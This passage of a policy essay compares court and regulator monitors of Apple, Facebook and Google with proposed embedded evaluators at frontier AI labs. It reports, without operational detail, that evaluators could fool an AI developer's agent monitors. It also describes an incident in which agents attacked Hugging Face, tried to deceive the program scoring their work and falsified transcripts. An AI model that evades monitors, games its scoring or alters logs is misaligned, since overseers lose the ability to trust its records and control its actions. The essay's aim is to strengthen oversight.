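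However, the two documentation projects overlapped. Microsoft says it received Europe's detailed definition in April 2006, and it agreed to the American rewrite in May. Lessons from one project probably helped the other, and the threat of European penalties may have sped up both. The Commission might have made slower progress if the American committee hadn't already spent years finding faults in the documentation.

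The Commission and the American parties may also have set different standards for when the work was done. In March 2009 the Commission decided that it no longer needed a full-time trustee, but a month later the American parties asked for another 18 months of supervision. This shows that the date on which a company is judged to have complied depends partly on who decides. It doesn't prove that the Commission was too lenient, because the two cases covered similar but not identical protocols.

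Rivals waited a long time to benefit under either system. By May 2007, more than three years after the Commission had ordered disclosure within 120 days, at least four companies had taken European licences: Quest, Xandros, ONStor and Juniper Networks. Frontier AI developers now release new models every few months, so a monitor working at that pace could still be testing a model after its developer had released several newer ones.

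## What happened with monitors at Apple, Facebook and Google?

Microsoft's monitors mostly checked documentation that rivals would use, so the rivals could tell whether it worked. At Apple, Facebook and Google, most monitors instead checked an internal programme, meaning the policies, training and reviews meant to stop the company from breaking the rules again. An AI developer's safety framework is a programme of this kind.

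### Apple's antitrust monitor

In 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had helped five of the six largest US e-book publishers conspire to raise prices. She ordered Apple to adopt antitrust policies and training, and on 16 October she appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to assess them for two years. The US Department of Justice and the states that had sued Apple proposed him and approved his fee, which Apple had to pay. Apple could object to their candidates but couldn't propose its own without their agreement.

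Bromwich was to judge Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, and Apple took this to mean that he should wait until January. He had understood from Cote that she wanted a fast start, so after six days he asked to interview members of Apple's board. Ten days later he accused the company of stalling. He then wrote to Tim Cook, the chief executive, and to the directors, urging them to deal with him directly rather than through their outside lawyers. His earlier monitorships had all come from settlements, according to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling on the dispute, *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015). He expected the same deference from Apple, which was still fighting its case.

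Bromwich proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15% administrative fee, plus $1,025 an hour for a colleague with the antitrust expertise he lacked. The bill for the first two weeks was $138,432, equivalent to about 109 hours at his own rate. That isn't a lot for a team starting a two-year project, but Apple suspected that he had started early to earn more. The two sides later agreed on $1,000 an hour in mediation.

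Apple asked Cote to remove Bromwich. She refused in January 2014, though she confirmed that Apple's staff could have a lawyer present at interviews. The following month an appeals panel let the monitorship continue, but on narrow terms. Bromwich could examine whether the compliance programme was appropriate and how Apple explained it to staff, but not whether staff were obeying the law.

In May 2015 the Second Circuit upheld Cote's refusal to remove Bromwich, but the judges criticized a statement he had supplied, which the plaintiffs filed with their brief against Apple. They thought that someone working for the court should have filed it separately. They also disliked the fee arrangement, under which he negotiated his hourly pay with Apple's opponents, and called the result "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances", though they had no power to review the arrangement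 in that appeal.

One of the three judges, Jesse Furman, put much of the blame on Apple. Cote had given the company a procedure for raising any objection within ten days, but Apple mostly didn't use it. It waited until the 90 days were almost over to ask her whether Bromwich could work during that period. She could probably have settled that question in October, before the two sides spent three months arguing about it.

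Bromwich did interview executives and directors, watch training sessions and read documents. But Apple rejected some of his requests as outside his remit, and others because the material was privileged, or legally protected as confidential legal advice. At his urging, Apple assessed where it was most likely to break antitrust law, but it refused to show him its conclusions. In his last report, *Fourth Report of the External Compliance Monitor* (2015), Bromwich complained that Apple had resisted giving him even favorable information about the attention it had paid to antitrust law in connection with Apple Music.

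He wrote that Apple's directors knew about these access problems but apparently didn't think it was their job to fix them. That is a discouraging precedent for the September 2026 accord, which relies on a board committee at each company to act on the auditor's reports.

The programme still improved a lot. Apple had few, if any, formal antitrust procedures when Bromwich started, and two years later it had a set that he considered adequate. It had assigned an online course to about 10,000 employees, and its senior executives were discussing antitrust questions more often when they planned new business. Neither side asked for an extension. In *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, Cote (2015) let Bromwich's term expire that October and credited the injunction and the monitorship with a complete overhaul of Apple's programme.

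But much of that overhaul was on paper. Apple finished many of the procedures late and told Bromwich nothing about how it was using them, so he couldn't tell whether they would work. He was also partly assessing his own advice, since Apple had adopted most of his recommendations. Nobody tested whether an Apple manager who was offered another price-fixing deal would turn it down, and the appeals court's reading of Bromwich's mandate would probably have stopped him from trying.

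### Why Facebook's assessor gave it a favourable report

In 2012 the FTC settled a complaint that Facebook had let outside apps collect information that users had tried to restrict. The FTC's order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years. Facebook used the accounting firm PwC, which concluded in April 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the report.

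By then Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Much of it came from a personality quiz that collected information about the people who took it and about their friends. EPIC's *FOIA Cases* dates the collection to between 2014 and 2016, within the periods that PwC's 2015 and 2017 reports covered. 9to5Mac's *PwC audit gave Facebook’s privacy protections a pass* pointed out that Facebook already knew about the problem when PwC finished the second report.

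In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018) blamed the type of review. Facebook had chosen an attestation, in which an assessor checks whether there is evidence for the assertions a company's managers make about its programme. Facebook's managers had written the assertions themselves. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar kind of certificate to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar and the certifier confirms that the company cleared it.

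Suppose the managers assert that every outside developer has agreed to the company's data policy. The assessor picks 50 developers, finds 50 signed agreements and reports no exceptions. The company could pass this test and still send developers data that users had chosen not to share. To check for that, the assessor would open an account, switch off all sharing, install one of those developers' apps and see what data the app received.

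Some phone makers could retrieve Facebook users' data for their own devices. In its first report, in 2013, PwC warned that it had seen little evidence that Facebook checked whether these companies were following its rules. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), Facebook responded by replacing the control that PwC had tested with an easier one, which only required manufacturers to agree to its data policy. PwC tested the new control and found no exceptions.

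PwC's staff had therefore looked hard enough to find a real weakness. A more diligent or independent assessor would not have solved the problem, because Facebook could lower the standard afterwards. The FTC had PwC's 2013 warning and could have objected. But it blacked out the finding in the version it released to the public, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Fails to Police Device Makers’ Use of Personal Data*, so outsiders could not object.

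Testing Facebook's conduct might not have prevented the Cambridge Analytica affair. When the quiz was running, Facebook allowed apps to collect data about users' friends, and the quiz's developer broke the rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica. A tester could have shown how much data the app was collecting, which might have raised concern, but the transfer took place outside Facebook's systems.

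The auditors under the September 2026 accord will be in much the same position as PwC, because each developer decides what its own controls are for. If an auditor reported that a developer wasn't checking how its staff used an unreleased model, the developer could replace the check with a policy staff had to sign, and the next report would be clean.

### How the 2019 order changed the assessor's job

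In 2019 the US government sued Facebook for violating the 2012 order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which took effect in April 2020 and runs for 20 years. Facebook still chooses and pays the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, but the FTC (2019) set much stricter rules for the work:

- The assessor may not base any finding primarily on what Facebook's managers assert, and must sign a statement confirming this.
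- Each report must list the documents, tests and interviews behind its findings and explain why this evidence is sufficient.
- The assessor must identify any gaps or weaknesses in the programme.
- Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor, although it can still withhold privileged material.
- The FTC can obtain the assessor's files within ten days of asking, and the assessor can't refuse by claiming that they are confidential or privileged.
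- Every quarter, the assessor meets a committee of independent directors, partly without managers in the room. Facebook can't remove the assessor without that committee's approval.

Besides these rules on the quality of the evidence, the FTC specified what the privacy programme must contain, so that Facebook couldn't set itself weak standards. For example, when developers receive user data for their own apps, Facebook can no longer just have them sign a policy. It must also monitor them with manual reviews, automated scans and some form of testing at least once a year.

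The first report under the new rules was much less flattering. The consulting firm Protiviti examined the programme from October 2020 to April 2021 and found that its main foundations were in place, but Facebook still had substantial work to do. According to MLex, one problem was that Facebook hadn't fully established independent standards and oversight for privacy. Facebook's own account, *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021), presented the report as an objective first step in a long process.

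Too much changed at once to conclude that the new rules turned a lenient assessment into an honest one. Protiviti was a different firm, it was judging a new programme six months after its launch, and the standard was higher. The FTC had also told the assessor to look for weaknesses. Even so, Protiviti's report was far more useful to the FTC than PwC's because it described specific failings and the evidence for them.

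In 2023 the FTC used the report as a basis for proposing a tougher order. Its *Order to Show Cause* proposed to stop Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the company's privacy programme had no material gaps. An assessor who found one serious gap could then hold up every Meta product launch, so Meta would have a much stronger reason to pressure the assessor or look for a more lenient one.

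Meta objected that the FTC was ignoring the facts. In *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), it maintained that its programme was "working well" and that it would have spent more than $5 billion on it by the end of that year. *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) notes that the FTC rejected several of Meta's arguments in January 2025. In April 2026, almost five years after Protiviti's report, Meta was still asking a court to stop the FTC from reopening the order, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

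The 2023 case also involved two lapses that an assessor might have found by using the products. Facebook had promised in 2018 that apps would lose access to a user's private data if the user hadn't opened them for 90 days. According to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, a coding oversight let some apps keep receiving the data until June 2020, when a Facebook engineer noticed. Facebook had also told parents that children using its Messenger Kids app could talk only to contacts the parents had approved. But for more than a year, some children could join group chats with people their parents hadn't approved.

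Both lapses began before the 2020 order took effect. The faulty code in Messenger Kids affected group chats that a child started on an Android device by selecting several contacts at once. A tester with a few trial accounts might have caught the error quickly, but only by trying the right combination of contacts and devices.

### Google's privacy assessments

Google accepted a similar FTC order in 2011, and its first assessments had the same weakness as Facebook's. Gray found that they covered just seven points, such as whether Google had a written privacy programme, had employees working on it and adjusted it when the business changed. A company could satisfy all seven and still collect far more data than its users expected.

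PwC assessed Google too, and in 2012 it concluded that Google had a comprehensive privacy programme. That year the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, and the FTC sued. The bypass happened in users' own browsers, so an assessor could have detected it without access to Google's systems. MLex notes that at Google, as at Facebook, the FTC acted because of press reports rather than assessors' findings.

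Gray adds that another US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, fined Google in 2012 for not being fully forthright in an investigation of its Street View cars. She argues that a review based on managers' assertions makes little sense for a company that has just been punished for a lack of candor. Her argument applies more widely, because an assessor usually comes in after a company has given an authority reason to doubt its word.

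### A trustee and a technical expert for the Privacy Sandbox

The UK tried a different arrangement with Google. Google planned to stop its Chrome browser from supporting third-party cookies, small files that let advertisers follow people from one website to another, and replace them with its own tools, called the Privacy Sandbox. The CMA worried that the change would hurt other advertising companies while Google kept its own sources of data. In February 2022, the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google not to design the tools to favour its own advertising business and not to remove the cookies until the CMA's competition concerns had been resolved.

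Two outside firms helped the CMA monitor Google's commitments. The monitoring trustee was ING, a Dutch bank with experience of trustee work, and the technical expert was S-RM, a cybersecurity and investigations consultancy. The split makes sense because a trustee can check whether Google trained its staff, kept records of its decisions and consulted other companies, but it takes an engineer to check whether Google's systems keep a restricted set of data away from its advertising teams.

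When two firms divide the work, both can miss a problem. Suppose Google's records show that a manager approved an exception to the data restrictions. The trustee sees the approval but may not understand what the exception allows, while the expert sees an unusual data flow but may not know that anyone approved it. The two firms would have to share their findings regularly. An AI developer's monitor would probably need the same mix of skills, because few people know how to both run a compliance review and test a model.

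The public could follow this case better than most because the CMA published regular progress reports summarising the monitoring. The CMA found that Google was following the agreed process, but still had dozens of concerns about the tools themselves in early 2024. This was consistent with Google's commitment, which was to work through the concerns before removing the cookies, with no deadline for resolving them.

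Google announced in 2024 that it would keep third-party cookies after all, and in April 2025 it dropped its plan for a new prompt asking users to choose whether to allow them. The CMA released Google from its commitments that October. The monitors had spent three years checking preparations for a change that didn't happen, so the case gives little idea of how well the monitoring would have worked if Google had been about to make a change worth billions of dollars.

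### The technical committee in the US search case

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered remedies against Google for illegally maintaining its monopoly in internet search. He barred exclusive distribution deals for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini chatbot app. Google also has to share some search data with qualified competitors, which could include companies that make AI chatbots. As in the Microsoft case, a technical committee helps enforce the judgment.

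Mehta specified the details that December. The committee's members must have expertise in fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence, economics and data security. They can't have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before joining, and can't work for either in the year after leaving. Both periods are half as long as those for Microsoft's committee, perhaps because so many people who understand search and AI work for Google or its rivals. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

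The committee brings outside experts closer to a frontier developer's products than most competition cases have, but it deals with generative AI only as a competition issue. It can help decide which companies should get Google's data and how to protect users' privacy when Google shares it. It has no mandate to ask whether Gemini is dangerous or whether Google tested it properly. If the committee works well, though, it will show that a court can find enough qualified people who don't have disqualifying conflicts of interest. Finding such people is a serious worry for AI safety monitoring too.

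### What the record covers

The table covers the cases in which a monitor's findings, or a summary of them, are public.

| Case | What the monitor checked | Access | Findings | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2013–2015 | Antitrust policies, procedures and training | Interviews, training sessions and documents, with many refusals | Much stronger programme, untested in practice | Apple adopted most of the recommendations |
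| Facebook under the 2012 order | Privacy controls that its managers had defined | Evidence for those controls | Controls effective, with a warning in 2013 | Facebook replaced the control behind the warning |
| Facebook under the 2019 order | A programme with contents set by the FTC | All relevant material that isn't privileged | Foundations in place, but many gaps | FTC proposed a tougher order, still in dispute in April 2026 |
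| Google's first US privacy assessment | Seven general features of its privacy programme | Largely policies and managers' assertions | Comprehensive programme | No known change from the assessment; FTC sued after a press report |
| Google in the UK, 2022–2025 | How it prepared to replace cookies | Internal records and technical systems | Google followed the agreed process | Google dropped its plan and the CMA released it |

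The evidence behind the table is thin, mainly because most monitors' work is confidential. The FTC's preliminary findings against Facebook contain more than 1,000 numbered paragraphs, but the public version has many blank pages. *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (Swift, 2021) found that the redactions in Protiviti's first report made it impossible to judge whether Facebook was fully complying.

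The European Commission accepted commitments with monitoring trustees from Amazon in 2022 over its treatment of independent sellers, from Apple in 2024 over iPhone payments, and from Microsoft in 2025 over its Teams software. The commitments are public, but the trustees report to the Commission in confidence, so outsiders can't yet tell from these cases how well the monitoring works.

The documents that become public probably make monitors look worse than they are. EPIC requested PwC's assessments in March 2018, just as the Cambridge Analytica story broke, and Facebook explained how it had changed its controls only when a senator asked. An assessor who quietly persuades a company to fix a fault doesn't attract such attention. The public record can also make monitors look better than they are, because an assessor can miss a problem that nobody else discovers.

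There is also no comparison group like the one in the Gujarat experiment, so nobody knows what Apple would have done without Bromwich. Apple had just lost a trial, had to appoint an antitrust compliance officer anyway, and had a judge watching it. Any of these might have led it to improve its training. Five arrangements at three companies are too few to separate these influences statistically, especially since courts and regulators chose the companies because they already suspected or had proved misconduct.

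Authorities could make the record more useful without exposing trade secrets. Bromwich's last report has redactions too, but he listed what he had asked for, what Apple had refused and which recommendations it had carried out. Where Apple's information was blacked out, a note described the kind of material missing. Readers can therefore tell that he never saw the conclusions of Apple's risk assessment, and can trust his overall verdict a little less.

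## How much would a trustee need to see, and could it see it?

Bromwich could report that Apple had withheld its risk assessment because he knew the assessment existed. A trustee at a frontier AI developer would often not know what to ask for. Much of the evidence is in software the company wrote for its own use and keeps changing, and no outsider has a list of it.

### What evidence does each kind of promise need?

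A trustee could draw on six types of evidence. Documents, staff interviews and test results are familiar from other industries. The trustee could also examine logs (the records that computer systems keep automatically), internal models that the developer uses but hasn't released, and live systems, such as the software that monitors AI agents while they work. How much of this evidence it needs depends on whether the developer promised to carry out a step, maintain a condition or reach a sound judgement about risk.

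| Evidence | A step, such as hiring an auditor | A condition, such as keeping model weights secure | A judgement, such as deciding that a model is safe to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Usually enough | Show the rules, but not whether staff follow them | Show the reasoning that the company wrote down |
| Staff interviews | Useful if a document is unclear | Reveal habits that differ from the rules | Reveal doubts that never reached the final report |
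| Logs | Confirm dates | Main evidence for past months | Show how the model behaved in real use |
| Test results | Confirm that a promised test took place | Show whether safeguards worked on the day | Main evidence, if the trustee gets full transcripts |
| Internal models | Rarely needed | Show whether a safeguard is still switched on | Let the trustee repeat the tests |
| Live systems | Rarely needed | Show whether safeguards work today | Show whether safeguards are as strong as the company assumed |

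Suppose a developer promises that only 200 named engineers can open its model weights. The written policy lists 200 names, but the access log shows 260 accounts. An engineer explains that the other 60 belonged to contractors who have since left. The trustee asks to try one of those accounts on the live system, and it still works. Without that test, the trustee would have reported a lapse that was already over, and if it had seen only the policy, it would have reported that the company was keeping its promise.

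In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that evaluators need to check documents, staff and systems against each other, because each has its own weakness. A company can tidy its documents before a visit. Employees may tell an evaluator about worries they haven't raised with management, but may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator can't read. Tests on live systems are the hardest to stage-manage, but can set off false alarms or disrupt real work.

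### What can random checks find?

Suppose the developer also promises that a second engineer will approve every use of its unreleased weights, and that staff and their programs use the weights a million times a year. The trustee can't investigate a million uses, so it picks some at random. If a share q of the uses lacked approval, one random check has a chance of 1 − q of finding nothing wrong. The chance that n checks all find nothing wrong is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of finding at least one breach is

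1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of uses lacked approval, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, because 1 − 0.99^300 is about 0.95. Fifty checks would have only a 39% chance.

| Share of uses without approval | Breaches in a million uses | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 |

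The number of records a trustee needs to check depends on how common breaches are and hardly at all on how many records there are. A small sample is therefore enough to find habitual carelessness. If 300 sampled records show no breaches, it is unlikely that more than 1% of uses lacked approval. But 1% of a large number of uses could still be thousands of breaches, so the sample doesn't show that the developer kept its promise.

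The formula assumes that the trustee recognises every breach it sees. A missing approval is easy to recognise, but a breach is much harder to spot in a transcript of an AI agent's work, which can be extremely long. A trustee that recognises only half of the breaches it sees would need about 600 checks instead of 300.

It also assumes that the trustee draws the sample. If the developer hands over 300 records it has already looked through, q is zero in that set, and checking them will find nothing. This can happen without dishonesty. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A sample of the monitored traffic, however large, would have contained none of those tests.

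Amodei conceded a similar point about Anthropic's risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages. "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," he wrote, as quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). A trustee would need the complete list of records, a sample of its own choosing, and a way to check that the list is complete. For example, it could compare the agent logs with the bills for computing power, since an agent that left no log would still have used computing power.

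Random checks are almost useless when a single event matters, such as a thief copying the weights once. If one of the million uses was a theft, 300 random checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding it, and the trustee would have to check 950,000 uses for a 95% chance. It would do better to look for suspicious records, such as very large transfers at night, or to test whether the live system would stop a thief.

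### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models through an API, which lets them send a model questions and receive its answers. They can study the model this way, but not who uses it inside the company or what happens when it misbehaves there. An embedded assessment, usually done from inside the developer's offices, lets them see both.

METR carried out the first one at a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, to see whether a misbehaving agent could escape notice. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. Some agent activity never reached the monitors, and the employee could reliably fool the monitors about activity that did. Anthropic fixed one of the weaknesses within a day.

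METR described another fault as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester with only an API would probably have missed it, which is good evidence that embedded access is useful. It is also a reason to doubt how much a trustee could learn from documents, since Anthropic can't have documented a fault it didn't know about.

The pilot was small, though, and covered only a subset of the monitoring systems. METR's account doesn't mention any test of what happened after a monitor raised an alarm. Charnock and colleagues also note that METR described no formal procedure for responding if Anthropic had refused to fix the faults. Anthropic had invited METR and acted on at least some of the findings, so the pilot is little evidence of how the same access would work at a reluctant company.

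### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the assessment in unusual detail.

OpenAI chose the scope of the review and, Fortune (2026) reported, asked the team to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed came from 7 July or later. The review covered how the agents behaved, but not OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for repairs or earlier incidents during training. The team therefore had no mandate to ask why staff who had linked suspicious activity to the tests in June hadn't stopped them,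 which would have been one of the first questions for a trustee checking safety promises.

On 28 July, the day before the team arrived, METR published its view of what such investigations require. The list, which The Decoder summarised, is a useful standard for judging what the team got.

| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What the team got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | It couldn't query the model involved |
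| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, with perhaps 10% of agent activity missing from the transcripts |
| Interviews with staff | Staff answered questions and collected data on request |
| Searches of the training data | Earlier training incidents were out of scope |

The team also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. For part of the period before 7 July, it had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. The agents' aim had been to deceive the program that scored their work, and they falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, though always on a small scale. So even a complete log can mislead an investigator if the agents being investigated can alter it.

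OpenAI gave the team more access as the work went on. It had planned for two days, but invited the team back twice, first to clear up questions about the data and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts after the team pointed out gaps. It also supplied raw records of the models' reasoning, which developers usually guard closely. The team had so much material that it had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The team used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI but took no payment.

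OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the team to quote thirty passages of raw model reasoning, while the private version contained more than a hundred. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its main conclusions, but when access depends on an invitation, concern about future invitations can affect what investigators report.

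### From invitations to pledges

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators permanently (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants them to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose its supervisor or end the arrangement.

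OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expressed general support. In October, METR reported on three more weeks at OpenAI, during which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee tested the company's internal monitoring. They found new vulnerabilities, as METR had at Anthropic. By then six METR employees had started work at Anthropic under the new pledge. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

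"Employee-like" access could mean many things, because a salesperson and a head of security have access to different systems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report. Without a standard, a developer could give its evaluators desks and laptops, keep them out of the systems that matter, and truthfully say it had kept its word.

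METR's first results from Anthropic also show how much the redaction rules matter. Amodei had proposed letting a developer remove information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to someone else or dangerous to security, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company couldn't veto METR's conclusions. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had a broader right to redact its November report on AI-driven research at the company, covering any non-public information. Anthropic redacted heavily and said this was to protect information that could help rival developers move faster.

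That explanation is plausible, because the best evidence of how quickly AI is accelerating a company's research is likely to include the methods behind the speedup, which are what a rival would most like to know. Even a narrow exception for commercial secrets could therefore remove a lot of the evidence on this risk. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

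A trustee could do better by giving the full evidence to an authority and a redacted version to the public. Officials could then judge whether a redaction protected a trade secret or just saved the company embarrassment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that auditors give complete reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and publish a summary or redacted report.

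### What would full access look like?

Charnock and colleagues propose that employee-like access should let evaluators see what the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see, depending on the task. Under their proposal, if evaluators ask for more, the developer should agree unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them the reason.

This is a big improvement on a promise of access, since anyone can compare an evaluator's permissions with those of a particular colleague. But evaluators still wouldn't see anything their colleagues couldn't see. If OpenAI's researchers didn't have the missing 10% of the agents' activity, equal access wouldn't have given it to evaluators. Giving reasons for refusals also has limited value if nobody can overrule the refusals. Apple gave Bromwich reasons for many of its refusals, and he still didn't get the documents.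 A trustee could take a refusal to its authority, as a merger trustee can when a company withholds records.

The paper recommends continuous assessments, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two days, and a trustee that visited a developer on ten random days a year would have about a 5% chance of being there during an incident that long. It could read the logs later, but only if they were complete and unaltered, and the damage would already be done. American regulators already keep inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants and the largest banks. If a developer won't accept permanent inspectors, unannounced visits would at least stop it from preparing for inspections, though the developer would need to vet the visitors and set up their equipment in advance.

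The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, covering their methods, evidence, findings, remaining doubts and any recommendations that the developer hadn't carried out. The developer could correct factual errors and redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Evaluators would keep control of the text and say whether any redacted information mattered to their conclusions. The developer would then publish its response, including reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

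Quarterly reports would suit companies that release new models every few months, and California's SB 53 already sets a default three-month schedule for sending the state a summary of risks from internal AI use. Charnock and colleagues mention that an agreement could encourage developers to take part by letting them withdraw and block the findings, as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place. That option would undermine the rest, because a developer would be most tempted to use it when the findings were worst, and the paper doesn't include it in its final recommendations.

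Its minimum programme covers the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of models. The security of model weights, the promise for which a trustee would be most useful, is instead among its high-priority extensions, which developers could pursue alongside the minimum, perhaps starting with a pilot of an agreed length. Embedded access suits weight security because a proper test may involve attacking live security systems, which evaluators can't do through an API.

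For now, even with very good access, a trustee could catch many honest mistakes and careless breaches, but it couldn't promise to catch a developer determined to mislead it. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they considered the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels weren't yet feasible. METR's embedded work has since gone further than most earlier assessments, but its staff at OpenAI still had to take the company's word on some points.

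### Would access put secrets at risk?

Developers worry that evaluators will learn their trade secrets. An evaluator checking the monitoring system might overhear how the company trains its next model, and would still know it after leaving. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, separate workspaces, limits on what leaves the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. They point out that evaluators under strict enough rules could be less of a risk than the developer's own staff, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

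That answer works well for individual evaluators but less well for their organisations. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and for its first risk report it had access to the most capable internal models at four developers, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Evaluators who worked inside more than one company could unintentionally carry ideas between them. Separate teams would reduce this risk, but few people are qualified to staff them. Some American patent cases have managed a similar problem by having outside experts read a company's source code on secured computers that log every inspection, without letting them take copies away.

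The theft of model weights would do more damage than a leaked idea. Each additional person with access gives attackers another account to steal or another employee to bribe. Attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but losing a key to an unreleased model would have been much more serious.

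The risk depends on how the evaluator gets access. Remote testing can require a developer to send credentials over the internet, while an embedded evaluator can use a company computer that never leaves the building. A trustee checking weight security needs to read the logs, see who can open the weights, and watch security staff try to break in, but it doesn't need to be able to copy the weights. Read-only access to records would be enough for most of this, and the European Central Bank's inspectors get that kind of access when they examine a bank's systems.

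### Would access create legal risks or cost too much?

A developer that invites evaluators in may be producing evidence against itself. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its own security consultant. An evaluator's notes could end up in court the same way. If embedded assessments stay voluntary, careful developers will create such records while careless ones avoid them, which is unfair and discourages developers from taking part.

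A contract can reduce the risk by requiring the evaluator to warn the developer about any legal demand for the evaluator's notes, where the law allows this, and to ask the court to keep them confidential. But Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers will largely have to accept the remaining risk, since an assessment is meant to find out whether something is wrong. They are right, and a law requiring every large developer to accept assessments would remove the unfairness. Evaluators also need legal protection, because they would have a reason to test less if a developer could sue them for attacking its systems during an agreed test.

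Legal privilege is harder to deal with. Apple and Facebook could both withhold privileged material from their monitors. If a developer's lawyers ran an investigation into an escaped model, they might claim privilege over the interviews and the final report. Privilege generally protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so a trustee's mandate could still guarantee access to the logs, the model and the engineers.

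Staff time is a less serious objection. Engineers have to explain their systems, lawyers have to agree terms, and security staff have to vet visitors. The work at OpenAI took three times as many days as planned, during an emergency. But OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so an assessment that prevented one such incident could justify a lot of staff time. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would save time for both sides.

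Embedded work may strain evaluators more than developers, because it takes evaluators' few specialists away from testing new models. Money is becoming less of a constraint for at least one evaluator, METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It will take longer to train people who understand a developer's systems well enough to find what its engineers missed.

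Classified material is different because the secrets belong to a government, so the developer can't agree to share them. A developer might hold classified results from tests of whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, or run a version of the model on a military network. The trustee would need staff with security clearances, and the government would also have to decide that they needed the information for their work. Staff without clearance could still inspect the premises without reading the secrets, since American facilities for highly classified information already admit uncleared visitors if they give up their phones and stay with an escort. If no one on the trustee's team could get clearance, a government body would have to check that part of the promise, and the trustee should make clear in its report that it hadn't checked that part itself.

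## Why is checking an AI model harder than checking a market remedy?

Even with full access, a trustee needs a standard to compare its evidence with. The supermarkets' trustee compares the twelve stores with their business plans, and when the sale closes, it can read the deeds. An AI developer usually writes its own standard and can change it, and its tests against that standard are often inconclusive.

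### Standards that the developer can rewrite

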